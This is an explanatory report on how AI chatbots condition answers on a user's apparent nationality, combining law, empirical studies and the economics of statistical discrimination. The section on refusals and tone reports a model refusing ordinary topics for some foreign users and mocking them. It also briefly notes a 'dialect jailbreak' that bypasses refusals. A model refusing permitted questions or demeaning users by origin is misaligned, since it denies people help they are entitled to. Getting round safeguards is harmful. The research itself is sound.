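# Legal and economic limits on nationality-conditioned behavior in AI systems

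## Nationality, national origin and what it means to condition on them

An AI chatbot can give two people different answers to the same request because of where they seem to come from. Suppose two users, with accounts under the names Priya Sharma and Emily Clark, ask in identical words what to cook for friends on Saturday. Priya gets a recipe for chana masala and Emily gets one for roast chicken, though neither mentioned India or England or asked for anything traditional. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to language models (the text-trained systems behind chatbots) under different names, and got suggestions specific to the culture each name evoked. Changing an answer to fit a guessed user identity without being asked to is usually called implicit personalization.

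An AI system that adapts a recipe to where a user comes from does little harm, but one that adjusts a salary figure, a refusal or an interest rate on the same basis might, and this can start to look like discrimination. Economists call it statistical discrimination when someone uses a person's group to predict something unobserved about that person, and US and EU law have their own tests. All of these tests depend on exactly what the system reacted to, because "where a user comes from" can mean a passport, a birthplace, an ancestry, an address or a way of spelling.

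There are also decent reasons to want some of this behavior. Language models lean towards Western and especially American habits, and one proposed remedy is to fit answers to each user's culture. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) take up this remedy but warn that too much of it can perpetuate stereotypes and oversimplify the identities of people who belong to two cultures.

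### Five attributes behind one word

Nationality, also called citizenship, is strictly speaking a legal relationship. The Council of Europe's *European Convention on Nationality* (1997) defines it as "the legal bond between a person and a State" and adds that it does not indicate ethnic origin. Each state decides under its own law who its nationals are, so a person can hold several nationalities or none.

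In US law, national origin means the country where a person was born or, more broadly, the country their ancestors came from. The Supreme Court adopted this reading in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing Co.* (1973) and distinguished national origin from citizenship. Cecilia Espinoza, a Mexican citizen living lawfully in Texas, therefore lost her case against a company that refused to hire non-citizens but employed many Mexican Americans.

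The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is the federal agency that handles job discrimination complaints. Its *Guidelines on Discrimination Because of National Origin* cover birthplace and ancestry, and also protect people who have the physical, cultural or linguistic characteristics of a national origin group. A printing of the same rules that contains the EEOC's *Scope of title VII protection* (2014) also covers complaints based on a name that people associate with such a group, a ground that matters a good deal for chatbots.

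The EU's term is "ethnic origin." According to *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), a Court of Justice press release on a Danish housing case, ethnic origin rests on a combination of factors, such as nationality, religion, language, cultural and traditional origin, and background. Neither nationality nor country of birth is enough on its own to establish it. In an earlier case, an Advocate General, one of the Court's legal advisers, said that one can tell "surprisingly little" about a person's ethnic origin from their place of birth, as quoted in a set of training slides by Farkas.

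Country of residence is where someone lives, and it determines which tax office, landlord-and-tenant rules and emergency number apply. Language, the last of the five, is whatever the person writes in, and English in particular does not tie a user to any country.

One person's nationality, national origin, ethnic origin, country of residence and language can all differ. Take Ani Sarkissian, who was born in Beirut to an Armenian family, holds only French nationality, lives in Berlin and writes to chatbots in English. Her national origin is Lebanese and her ethnic origin is Armenian, though a US court might also count the country her grandparents left as her national origin. Her case is unusual, but some of these attributes will also differ for anyone who has emigrated or whose parents did.

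### How a system comes to hold a guess

A chatbot rarely has access to a user's passport, so it has to rely on cues. A user's inferred origin is the system's guess, based on those cues, about where the user comes from. A proxy is a cue that correlates with a protected attribute and can stand in for it. A protected attribute is one on which the law restricts different treatment.

Some cues to a user's nationality reach an AI system before the user types anything. Google (2026) says its Gemini chatbot collects the user's language preferences and general area. The area comes from the device, the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) or the home and work addresses in the user's Google account. According to OpenAI's *EU privacy policy*, the company works out a general area from the IP address, partly for security and partly to give more accurate responses. When someone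 uses ChatGPT through an Apple device's built-in extension, the request includes the current time zone, country and language, according to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*.

All of that locates a device, or at best a home. It places Ani in Germany, and it would give Thailand as the location of a Dane on holiday in Phuket. The inferred location can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* warns that a VPN, which routes traffic through another network, may affect it.

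Names are cues about ancestry instead. Pawar and colleagues describe three ways a name can enter a conversation: the user types it, it appears in a document the user wants help with, such as a résumé, or the system has stored it from before. Some names reveal much more than others. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), a study of hiring, asked four models to guess the race or ethnicity of job candidates from only an honorific and a name. The models identified Arab names in 93.5% of answers but Black names in only 45.8%, and Mistral answered that it could not tell for 72% of the name-only versions. Ani's surname would probably reveal that her family is Armenian, but it would reveal nothing about Beirut or her French passport.

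The way people write can also signal their nationality. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (2024) used pairs such as *color* and *colour*, or *metro* and *tube*, in otherwise equivalent questions to signal an American or a British user. Miao and colleagues used details that a person would mention without thinking, such as buying a thermometer at Fnac.com or giving a phone number in the French format. The models named the right country around 80% of the time with one such detail, and almost always with two. A model may guess even without a cue. When the models were given only a question, with no conversation, most answers named no country, but Qwen-32B, one of the larger models tested, placed the user in the United States 94% of the time.

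Stored memory can carry a guess about a user's nationality into later conversations. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tried to get ChatGPT to remember political opinions. It stored nothing when they simply stated the opinions, even up to ten times. But after eight prompts discussing abortion, it saved a summary of several sentences explaining what the user believed and why. It then stored the next opinion immediately, from a single sentence in a new chat. The researchers could not tell how ChatGPT chose what to store, and an ordinary user is even less likely to know whether a remark about a grandmother in Lagos has been stored permanently.

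Finally, the operator, the company that builds a product on top of a model, can supply the guess. It puts the guess in the system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. An operator might write that its customers are mostly Turkish speakers in Germany, and the model will then apply that description to every user. The Future of Privacy Forum's *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems* lists system prompts and memories among the places where a personalized system may retain information about an individual.

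Cues such as a name, a dialect and a plain statement of origin are not quite interchangeable. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six ways of conveying the same user identity to seven models. The effects of the cues correlated highly overall but varied enough to change conclusions about bias. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) similarly distinguishes between asking for personal advice in Hindi and telling the model in English that the user is Indian.

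### From the guess to the answer

Holding a guess is not yet acting on it. Conditioning means letting an attribute of the user change the output when the request is otherwise the same. Miao and colleagues write the ideal case, in which a system adapts its answer to the user's background, as a formula:

$$P(y \mid X) = \sum_{B} P(y \mid X, B)\, P(B \mid X)$$

Here *X* is the conversation so far, *B* is a possible background for the user (in the study, a country) and *y* is an answer. The system's guess about the user is *P(B | X)*, the probability of each background given the conversation. Its use of that guess is *P(y | X, B)*, the probability of each answer given the conversation and a background. Suppose a conversation makes it 80% likely that the user is French and 20% likely that they are American, and the system would always give a French user an oven temperature in Celsius and an American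 one in Fahrenheit. It will then answer in Celsius 80% of the time. If *P(y | X, B)* is the same for every country, the guess drops out of the sum and does not affect the answer, no matter how certain the guess is.

The models that identified nearly every user's country after two cues still often gave the temperature, distance or price in the wrong units. A model's ability to tell where users come from is therefore not evidence that it treats them differently.

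The cue is part of *X*, however, so it can also shift the answer directly, with no guess in between. Someone who types *colour* may get British spellings back only because texts with one British spelling tend to contain others. The user sees the same result either way, and an outsider comparing two answers could not tell which had happened.

A cue can change a model's answer in three ways, and the easiest to inspect is a written rule. For its chat service Duck.ai, DuckDuckGo looks up the user's global region from the IP address and passes the model a time zone and a preferred system of units. A programmer decided which units each region gets, and another programmer can read that decision and reverse it.

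The effect of a retrieved profile is less clear-cut. The system adds what it has stored about the user to the model's input, next to the new question, and how the model uses it depends on its training. When Karadal and Keküllüoğlu asked ChatGPT eight questions on other subjects in fresh sessions, the answers leaned towards the politics implied by the stored opinions. The study was small, used a handful of invented personas and did not test national or ethnic origin. But the mechanism is not specific to politics, and a stored line about a user's home village would reach the model in the same way.

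Associations learned in training are the hardest to see, because nobody wrote them down and they may not appear in any file about the user. For example, early training versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts entirely in English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) examined five such conversations with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into readable text. In each one, the model represented the user's supposed native language well before it wrote a word of it. In the Russian case, the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" in the prompt to "champagne", so the reply did not depend on that word.

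The team's tool is known to invent details, so its output alone would be weak evidence. But the output led them to look for a particular fault in the training data, and they found prompts that had been translated into English, paired with replies left in the original language. From such examples, a model can learn that an English prompt may come from a Russian speaker and that it should look for signs of this, even though no one at the company asked for that behavior.

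### The person, the place and the request

Many answers mention a country or state without conditioning on anyone's origin. For example, the sales tax on a toaster is zero in Oregon but not in Texas, and the answer should reflect that difference regardless of who asks. A system is conditioning on the person if its answer changes when only the person changes, while the wording of the request and the place it concerns stay the same.

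Medicine offers a clean instance. For *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs* (2026), researchers edited exam-style medical questions to add phrases about the patient's cultural identity, in such a way that the correct answer stayed the same. The phrases triggered diagnostic errors anyway. (The person here is the patient and not the user, but the test works identically.)

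The separation is harder to make when the user doesn't name the place. Suppose Ani asks when her tax return is due, meaning in Germany. A system that infers Germany from her IP address is using an attribute of hers to decide which country's law applies. It could ask her instead. Sometimes the answer depends on nationality itself. Ani's citizenship determines whether she needs a visa for Japan, and a system that infers it from her surname will give her the rules for a citizenship she doesn't have.

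If Ani asks for an Armenian Christmas menu or prices in euros, a system that provides them is following her instruction and need not consider her origin. The case is harder when a user discloses her origin without asking the system to use it. If she mentions growing up in Tehran while asking about solvents, it is a stretch to read that as a request for a different answer.

### Six cases

In each of the six hypothetical cases below, an AI system gives an answer that depends on where the user lives or seems to come from.

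- **The tax question.** A user asks when a tax return is due and names no country. The system takes the user's country of residence from account data or the IP address and gives that country's deadline.

- **The salary question.** A user asks what salary to request for an engineering job and describes the post and ten years of experience. The system suggests a lower figure than it would otherwise have given, because the user's name seems Nigerian.

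- **The chemistry question.** A student asks how a class of pesticides acts on the nervous system. The system refuses because the user seems Iranian, though it answers the same question for other users.

- **The history question.** A user asks which of two states has the better claim to a disputed territory. The system softens the parts of its answer that are awkward for the user's apparent country, so users who seem to come from opposite sides of the border read different accounts.

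- **The family question.** A 24-year-old with a steady job asks whether to move out of the parental home. Because the user seems Indian, the advice leans towards duty to parents.

- **The loan offer.** A lender has an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, quote interest rates to people who apply for a personal loan. The rate depends partly on the applicant's inferred origin. The applicant sees a single number and has no other quote to compare it with.

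## How language models' answers change with a user's apparent origin

Researchers usually study these changes by asking a model the same question many times, varying only what the model can infer about the user, and comparing the answers. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B this way. The paper appeared at AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026, but its results describe models from 2024 or earlier.

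In one study, researchers placed a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. The biographies explicitly stated the user's origin, education or command of English. As a control, the researchers asked the same questions without a biography.

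A user's country alone had fairly little effect on accuracy. Among highly educated users from the US, Iran and China, GPT-4 and Llama 3 were about equally accurate for all of them. Claude was significantly less accurate for the Iranian users on both sets of questions, but more accurate than in the control condition for the Chinese users and the American man. For users with little education, Claude's accuracy dropped on both sets, and the other two models' accuracy dropped on the science questions. Country also had a larger effect among these users.

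Poole-Dayan and colleagues admit that the setup is artificial, since few people give their biography before asking a science question. A language model wrote most of the biographies, and such biographies tend towards caricature, which may have exaggerated the effects. The researchers also picked countries where they expected to find problems, and tested only in English. The Iranian result for Claude is somewhat more reliable than the rest, because the researchers adapted those biographies from real PhD students. But no one seems to have repeated this test on newer models, so it tells us little about the chatbots people use now.

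### Facts and quality

Most users never state where they come from, so a more realistic test has the model infer it from the conversation. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used 8,011 real chats by almost 1,400 people who had reported their birthplace, residence and other details. They put each chat before a new question and gave both to Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. The questions covered medical symptoms, legal rights, US government benefits, politically charged facts and salaries. Each called for a yes, a no or a number, and the right answer never depended on who was asking.

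Region of birth and region of residence were among the attributes that affected the models' answers most, along with age and religion. For groups defined by these attributes, the answers differed significantly on at least half of the questions in some subjects.

With thousands of chats, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, 2026) largely reran the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and the more recent Qwen3.6 27B, and measured how much the answers changed. They also added 26,521 chats by people in India and the US. Region of birth and residence again produced some of the largest gaps, but on the yes-or-no questions, even the groups furthest apart got different answers on at most about 2.5 questions out of 50. The finding replicates on a 2026 model, but the effect is much weaker than the original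 paper's title suggests.

A user's fluency in English also affects the quality of the answer. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real Chinese requests for help with writing and had a model translate each one into English at several levels of fluency. They gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open-weight models. Another model, which was also shown a good translation of the original request, then graded the responses out of five.

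Zhou and colleagues split fluency into parts such as vocabulary, organization and the development of ideas, each rated on a four-point scale. One extra point on a scale raised the response's quality score by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. If each step has the same effect, responses to users at the bottom of a scale would score about 0.1 to 0.4 points lower than responses to users at the top. The models did not copy misspellings, but they did mirror weak organization and limited vocabulary, which disadvantages people who use a chatbot because their English is weak.

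The grading model agreed only moderately with human readers, and model-generated mistakes may differ from those of real learners. It is also debatable whether this counts as conditioning on the person, because the wording of the request changes along with the user, and a muddled request might get a worse answer from anyone.

Changing the language of a question affects models differently. *BrainBench* (2026) compared English and Chinese versions of the same commonsense questions and found average accuracy of 66.6% in English and 64.0% in Chinese. GPT-5.4 with extended thinking scored 8.3 points lower in Chinese, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 6.0 points higher and got the best score of any model in either language.

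Accuracy scores can also miss changes in content. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.1, for scripts and other media about people in 22 jobs and household roles. The models made the main characters male more often than their direct answers about who does this work would suggest. The skew was significant in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, but much smaller when the researchers asked in English about characters from India, Kenya or Nigeria.

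### Advice and judgment

Both models that Kearney and colleagues tested recommended lower starting salaries to non-White users than to equally qualified White users, but the largest average gap was a little over $400 a year. When Neplenbroek and colleagues reran the experiment, the significant gaps between the groups furthest apart averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571, roughly half a percent of a $110,000 salary. Neither experiment used names as cues, so the results are only indirect evidence about the engineer whose name seems Nigerian.

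Family advice changes much more. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether an eldest child should take a job abroad when aging parents need support. The prompts were in English or the local language of one of ten countries, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India." Two other models scored each of the 840 answers from 1 (strongly favors family and community) to 5 (strongly favors the individual).

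| Prompt | Average score, nine countries outside the US | India |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, no country stated | 3.94 | 3.15 |
| Local language, country stated | 3.74 | 2.93 |
| English, country stated | 3.71 | 3.05 |

The score for Americans, who wrote in English and stated no country, was 4.23. On average, stating a country changed the score by about half a point, and using the local language alone changed it by about 0.3, but the effects varied by country. Asking in Hindi without mentioning India lowered the score by more than a point, and adding the country changed little. Users who wrote in English and said they were from Germany got slightly more individualist advice than Americans did.

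Among users who stated their country, Claude's advice favored the family more in the local language than in English. Gemini's advice showed the opposite pattern, and GPT-5.4's did not differ significantly between languages.

Ten dilemmas is a small sample, and the only baseline without a country or a foreign language came from the US. Given the uncertainty, the effect of a stated country on Claude could be zero. Jeripity Venkata translated the prompts with Google Translate, so the formality of written Hindi may explain part of the Indian result. The scoring models also knew each user's country, which could have biased their scores. This last problem seems minor, because Nigerians who stated no country sent the same English prompts as Americans, and their average was 4.17.

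This is still the best evidence on the family question, and it comes from fairly recent commercial models. An Indian user who mentions India or writes in Hindi will probably get advice more favorable to the parents than an American would. But the advice was still more individualist than Indians' survey answers would predict.

Stating a nationality changes many of the answers models give about international conflicts, but rarely pushes them in a consistent direction. For *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote scenarios set in the future in which one real state commits war crimes or other violations against another. In one part of the study, seven open-weight models assessed these scenarios for a law student who was from the aggressor state, from the target state, or whose country was not stated. Claude Opus 4.5 then compared the answers without being told who had asked.

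Each model got an index between −1 and 1, where 1 means that every answer moved towards the user's own country. The scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.12, and only Qwen3.5-397B's score of 0.12 was statistically significant. With MiniMax-M2.7, for example, the answer moved towards the user's country in 33% of comparisons and away from it in 23%. Much of the other variation may be noise, since rewording a prompt's opening sentence also changed the models' answers considerably.

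In one result that resembles the history question, both Qwen3.5 models treated the aggressor state more favorably when the user came from there than when the user named no country. No model was significantly harsher on the aggressor when the user came from the target state. All seven models are recent, but the study did not test any leading commercial chatbots this way.

### Refusals

Claude 3 Opus refused to answer almost 11% of the time when a biography described the user as foreign, with little education and weak English, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. For the same users, GPT-4 refused 0.03% of the time and Llama 3 refused 1.83% of the time, no more often than each did without a biography.

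Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found that Claude would not discuss some topics with less educated users from Iran or Russia. These topics included nuclear power, weapons, drugs, Judaism, the 9/11 attacks and anatomy. These refusals resemble the chemistry question, but the 11% figure mixes origin with education and language, so we cannot infer from it how Claude would have treated an Iranian chemistry student who writes good English.

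Newer studies do not show a general tendency for models to refuse foreigners. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B to respond in one sentence to prompts drawn from Wikipedia on race, gender, religion and politics. Some prompts stated that the user was a Singaporean, Black or White man who worked as a sales executive. Others did not describe the user but gave the instruction in Singlish (colloquial Singaporean English), African American Vernacular English or standard English.

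Qwen never refused. Compared with users explicitly identified as White, Gemma was 1.8 percentage points less likely to refuse those identified as Singaporean and 7.5 points more likely to refuse those identified as Black. When the instruction came in Singlish, refusals almost disappeared. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning the dialect gets around the model's safeguards.

Almost 98% of the refusals counted were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and only 38 were outright refusals on policy grounds. The prompts in dialect got few refusals, but they contained no biography, and standard English prompts without a biography also got few. A good part of the effect may therefore come from including any biography at all.

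The three commercial models in Jeripity Venkata's audit refused none of the 840 requests, including those from users in China, Russia and Nigeria. But the requests were about dilemmas such as marriage or aging parents, which give a model little reason to refuse. No one seems to have published a test of how a current commercial model answers a sensitive technical question when the user's apparent nationality varies, so the evidence for the chemistry case comes from a 2024 model.

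### Tone

Poole-Dayan and colleagues read Claude 3 Opus's refusals by hand and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of its responses to less educated users. The figure was under 1% for highly educated users and for the other two models. Some responses imitated broken English. In another, Claude declined a question as outside "the scope of your life experiences in your small village", although it could answer such questions for other users. The comparison is more about education than country, and nobody seems to have repeated it on newer models.

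Haq and Saldías measured milder changes. They used an automatic classifier to estimate how likely each response was to portray its subject negatively. Compared with White users, that probability was 0.8 percentage points lower for users who said they were Singaporean and 1.6 points higher for users who wrote in Singlish. In one example, the models referred vaguely to a former congressman's "legal trouble" when users stated their identity, but plainly mentioned his conviction or prison term when users wrote in dialect. In another, a response to a Black sales executive's question about anarchism in Algeria ended by wishing him luck with his sales work.

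### What the models react to

Weeber and colleagues found that the choice of cue can change conclusions about bias. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues tested this for race and gender in the US in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), using 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and legal rights. They conveyed the same identity through a name, a dialect, an earlier chat or a plain label, and measured how each cue changed the answers of GPT-5.2 and two small open models.

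Tonneau and colleagues found that models' answers depended more on how a prompt revealed a user's identity than on which identity it revealed. The shifts in answers for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 under the same cue, but shifts for the same group under different cues correlated at only about 0.66. With some cues, GPT-5.2's legal advice appeared more favorable to Black users, and with others it appeared more favorable to White users. Names produced little or no average gap between the two groups. The study did not compare nationalities, but its results make it risky to assume that a model will treat a Nigerian name like the sentence "I am from Nigeria."

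When the cue is an earlier chat, the model may be reacting mostly to the chat's topic. Neplenbroek and colleagues compared how well users' demographics and features of their chats, such as emotion, readability and topic, predicted the model's answers. Topic was generally the best predictor. A chat about luxury travel raised the salary a model later recommended, while one about job hunting or a tight budget lowered it. Recommendations could differ by up to $20,000 between individual chats, far more than any gap between groups.

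They also asked Kimi K2.6, a more powerful model, to guess seven user attributes from the chats. Country was not one of them. The model did better than always naming the most common group only for gender and English proficiency.

A model can treat people from different regions differently without guessing where they come from, because people in different regions tend to discuss different topics. For example, users in Europe and the Americas chat more about pets, and the models are more likely to recommend seeing a doctor in chats about pets, for no obvious reason. Topic explains only part of the difference, since controlling for it reduced the estimated influence of demographics by only about 14%.

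Yan, Wu and Le (2026) examined the internal workings of language models in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. They generated pairs of conversations on the same topics. Only one conversation in each pair contained cues to the user's race, gender or age, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, an African American celebration. Each conversation ended with a request for five movies. They tested five fairly small open-weight models, and none of the cues concerned nationality.

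A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Yan and colleagues compared the activations at the end of the movie request:

$$s = \frac{\lVert A_{\text{cue}} - A_{\text{neutral}} \rVert}{\lVert A_{\text{request}} \rVert}$$

Here *A*<sub>cue</sub> and *A*<sub>neutral</sub> are the activations after the two conversations, and *A*<sub>request</sub> is the activation when the model sees only the request. The larger *s* is, the more the cues have changed the model's internal state. At the layers that carried the effect, *s* often correlated with how much the list of movies changed. The highest correlation was 0.87, for cues suggesting an Asian user in Llama 3 8B. The correlation was weak where the cues did not change the recommendations.

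To test whether this signal actually causes the change, the researchers averaged the differences for a given cue into a single direction *v*, of length 1. They then altered the activations *h* while three of the models wrote their answers:

$$h' = h - \alpha\, v\,(v \cdot h)$$

With *α* = 1, this removes exactly the part of *h* that lies along *v*. With *α* = 5, it lowered the share of movies associated with the cued race by about 13 percentage points in one set of conversations with Qwen3-8B, while using a random direction instead had almost no effect. The method often worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics, which sometimes backfired on Mistral-7B. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by at most 2.8 points.

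However, setting *α* to 5 reverses the signal and makes it four times as large, because the formula multiplies the part of *h* along *v* by −4. The result is good evidence that the direction influences the recommendations, but it does not show that deleting the direction would be enough. The method was also imprecise when a conversation contained two kinds of cue, such as race and age. The targeted content fell significantly in only seven of 18 such settings, and the other kind stayed unchanged in only three of those seven.

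Yan and colleagues acknowledge that *v* might represent a topic rather than a kind of person. A conversation that mentions Kwanzaa could lead to movies about Black Americans because the two are related, whoever the user is. Anyone who wanted to stop a chatbot from reacting to nationality would first have to find a similar signal for nationality and show that removing it doesn't affect answers about the places and customs the user asked about.

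## Statistical discrimination in economic theory

The experiments show that language models treat some groups of users differently, but rarely show why. Economists have asked why employers discriminate since the 1950s, and they usually give one of two explanations. In taste-based discrimination, an employer pays members of a group less out of dislike for them. In statistical discrimination, an employer uses group membership to predict something they can't observe, such as how well an applicant will work, without disliking the group.

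*Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) defines statistical discrimination broadly. The decision-makers include employers, police officers and health care providers, and the group can also be one that people choose, such as the speakers of a language.

Economists use "discrimination" to mean different treatment of otherwise identical people from different social groups, according to *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019). An economist can therefore find discrimination in a loan offer without saying that the offer is illegal or even unfair.

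### Dislike

Gary Becker set out the taste-based theory of discrimination in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957). In his model, Black and White workers are equally productive, but some employers dislike employing Black workers and act as if doing so carried an extra cost. If a worker produces $50 an hour and the employer treats the dislike as a cost of $5 an hour, the employer will pay a White worker up to $50 and a Black worker up to $45.

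Kenneth Arrow pointed out that an employer without the prejudice could hire the same workers at $45, earn more and expand, so competition should eventually drive the prejudiced employers out. In *Some Models of Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market*, Arrow (1971) also worked through a model that correctly predicted segregated workplaces but wrongly predicted no wage gap.

Later models avoid this by assuming that job search is slow. Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, describes a 1995 model in which some employers refuse to hire Black workers. Because this makes it harder for Black workers to find another job, they accept lower wages, and even unprejudiced employers offer them less. A minority of prejudiced employers can therefore lower a whole group's pay. Still, Lang and Lehmann, in *Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market*, concluded that no single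 theory yet explained the racial gaps in both wages and employment.

Training could leave a language model with a fixed penalty against a group that doesn't depend on any prediction about the group's members. This penalty would have the same effects as Becker's $5, even though it isn't obvious what would count as a taste in a model or whether a model can dislike anyone.

### Phelps's rule

Edmund Phelps's *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972) models discrimination without assuming that employers dislike any group. The employer only wants to know how productive an applicant is and has to rely on an imperfect test. The same mathematics applies to an AI system that tries to infer what a user wants.

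Take the family question, and suppose the system tries to estimate how much a user values independence over family duty, from 0 to 100. Call the true value *q*. The system only has a signal *s*, its reading of what the user wrote:

$$s = q + e$$

Here *e* is noise, which averages zero and is unrelated to *q*. The system also knows the average *μ* for the user's country.

If the signal is above the country's average, the user may be unusually independent, or the noise may have pushed the signal up. To divide the credit between these explanations, the system can look at why signals vary among people from that country. Some of the variance comes from real differences and the rest from noise, and the share that comes from real differences is

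$$w = \frac{\operatorname{var}(q)}{\operatorname{var}(q) + \operatorname{var}(e)}$$

On average, then, only a fraction *w* of the distance between a signal and the country's average is real. The best guess starts at the average and moves that fraction of the way towards the signal:

$$\hat{q} = \mu + w\,(s - \mu) = w\,s + (1 - w)\,\mu$$

The guess is a weighted average of what the person said, with weight *w*, and the group's average, with weight 1 − *w*. If the trait and the noise are both normally distributed, no other rule based on the same information has a smaller average squared error. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, call *w* the reliability of the signal, a term from test theory.

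Suppose the system scores messages from two users in different countries at 50. The average is 60 in the more individualist country and 40 in the other, and the trait and the noise both have a standard deviation of 20. Each variance is then 400, so *w* is 400/800, or 0.5. The system's estimate is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 60 = 55 for the user from the more individualist country and 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 40 = 45 for the other.

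The two users gave the same evidence, so the whole ten-point difference comes from their countries. The difference shrinks as the system gets more evidence about each user. If each user sends four messages with independent noise and the readings average 50, the noise variance falls to 100 and *w* rises to 0.8. The guesses are then 52 and 48. A user's country affects the guess most in the first message of a new chat, when the system has almost no other information.

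(These numbers are invented, and how much nationality really predicts about a person's values is an empirical question.)

### When one group's signal is noisier

Phelps's rule can treat two people with the same signal differently even if their groups have the same average. Suppose both groups average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, but the noise in the signal has a standard deviation of 20 for the first group and 40 for the second. The weight on the signal is then 0.5 for the first group and 0.2 for the second. If the signal is 80, the system guesses 65 for someone in the first group and 56 for someone in the second. If the signal is 20, it guesses 35 and 44.

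This could easily happen to users whose language a model reads less well. Two equally strong engineers might describe their careers to a chatbot, one in English and one in Yoruba. If the model's reading of Yoruba is noisier, a good statistician would give the second description less weight and guess closer to the average. That adjustment hurts strong Yoruba-speaking engineers and helps weak ones. A language model may not make it correctly, or at all.

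Aigner and Cain deny that Phelps's model describes economic discrimination, because employers in it pay each worker what they expect that worker to produce, and two groups with the same average ability earn the same average wage. Onuchic addresses the disagreement by distinguishing discrimination between individuals, which clearly occurs in the model, from discrimination between groups, which does not.

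The groups' average pay stays equal only if pay rises linearly with estimated ability, and many decisions use a cutoff instead. Suppose an employer interviews everyone whose estimated ability is at least 60. Applicants from the group whose ability is easier to read need a signal of 70, while applicants from the other group need 100. About 24% of the first group get an interview but only 13% of the second, although the groups are equally able.

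With a cutoff of 40, the result reverses, and 87% of the group with the noisier signal pass, compared with 76% of the other group. Bohren and colleagues call a market "cherry-picking" when decision-makers are looking for the exceptional few, and "lemon-dropping" when they only want to weed out the worst. A noisy signal hurts people in the first kind of market and helps them in the second.

Aigner and Cain showed that risk aversion can also create a gap between groups. After seeing the signal, a decision-maker is still less certain about people from the group whose signal is less reliable. A lender that charges extra for uncertainty will therefore charge that group more on average, even if its members repay just as often as everyone else.

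All of this assumes that the errors are random. If a test underrates everyone in a group by the same amount, Aigner and Cain consider the error harmless because an employer can add the missing points back, but the employer can do that only if they know about the error. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models on texts in African American Vernacular English and standard American English. Every model rated the texts in African American Vernacular English as less professional in tone and their writers as less hireable, although the hireability gap was statistically significant in only 14 models. A recruiter who relied on such ratings without correcting them would underrate the typical speaker of the dialect, not only the strongest candidates. The study concerned a US dialect, but a model could underrate people who write in the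 English of Lagos or Delhi in the same way.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

Phelps took the difference between groups as given. In *The Theory of Discrimination* (1973), Arrow argued that employers' beliefs can create that difference. In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993), Coate and Loury developed his argument into a model of promotion in which two groups start out identical.

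Workers first decide whether to pay for training, which costs some of them more than others. Employers can't see who trained. They see a test result and the worker's group, and then decide whom to promote to a demanding job that only trained workers can do well. A worker will pay for training if it costs no more than

$$\text{gain from promotion} \times \big[P(\text{promoted} \mid \text{trained}) - P(\text{promoted} \mid \text{untrained})\big]$$

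A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how this can go wrong. Trained workers pass the test 90% of the time and untrained workers 30% of the time. Promotion is worth $10,000 to a worker. An employer gains as much from promoting a trained worker as it loses from promoting an untrained one, so it promotes anyone who is more likely than not to have trained. In both groups, 10% of people can train for free and 60% can train for $6,000 or less.

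Suppose employers believe that 60% of one group have trained. Someone from this group who passes the test has an 82% chance of being trained, so employers promote those who pass. Training then raises a worker's chance of promotion from 30% to 90%. That increase is worth $6,000, and exactly 60% of the group find training worth the price.

Suppose employers believe that only 10% of the other group have trained. Someone from this group who passes then has a 25% chance of being trained, so employers promote nobody from the group. Its members therefore gain nothing from training, and only the 10% who can get it for free do it. Both beliefs are thus correct.

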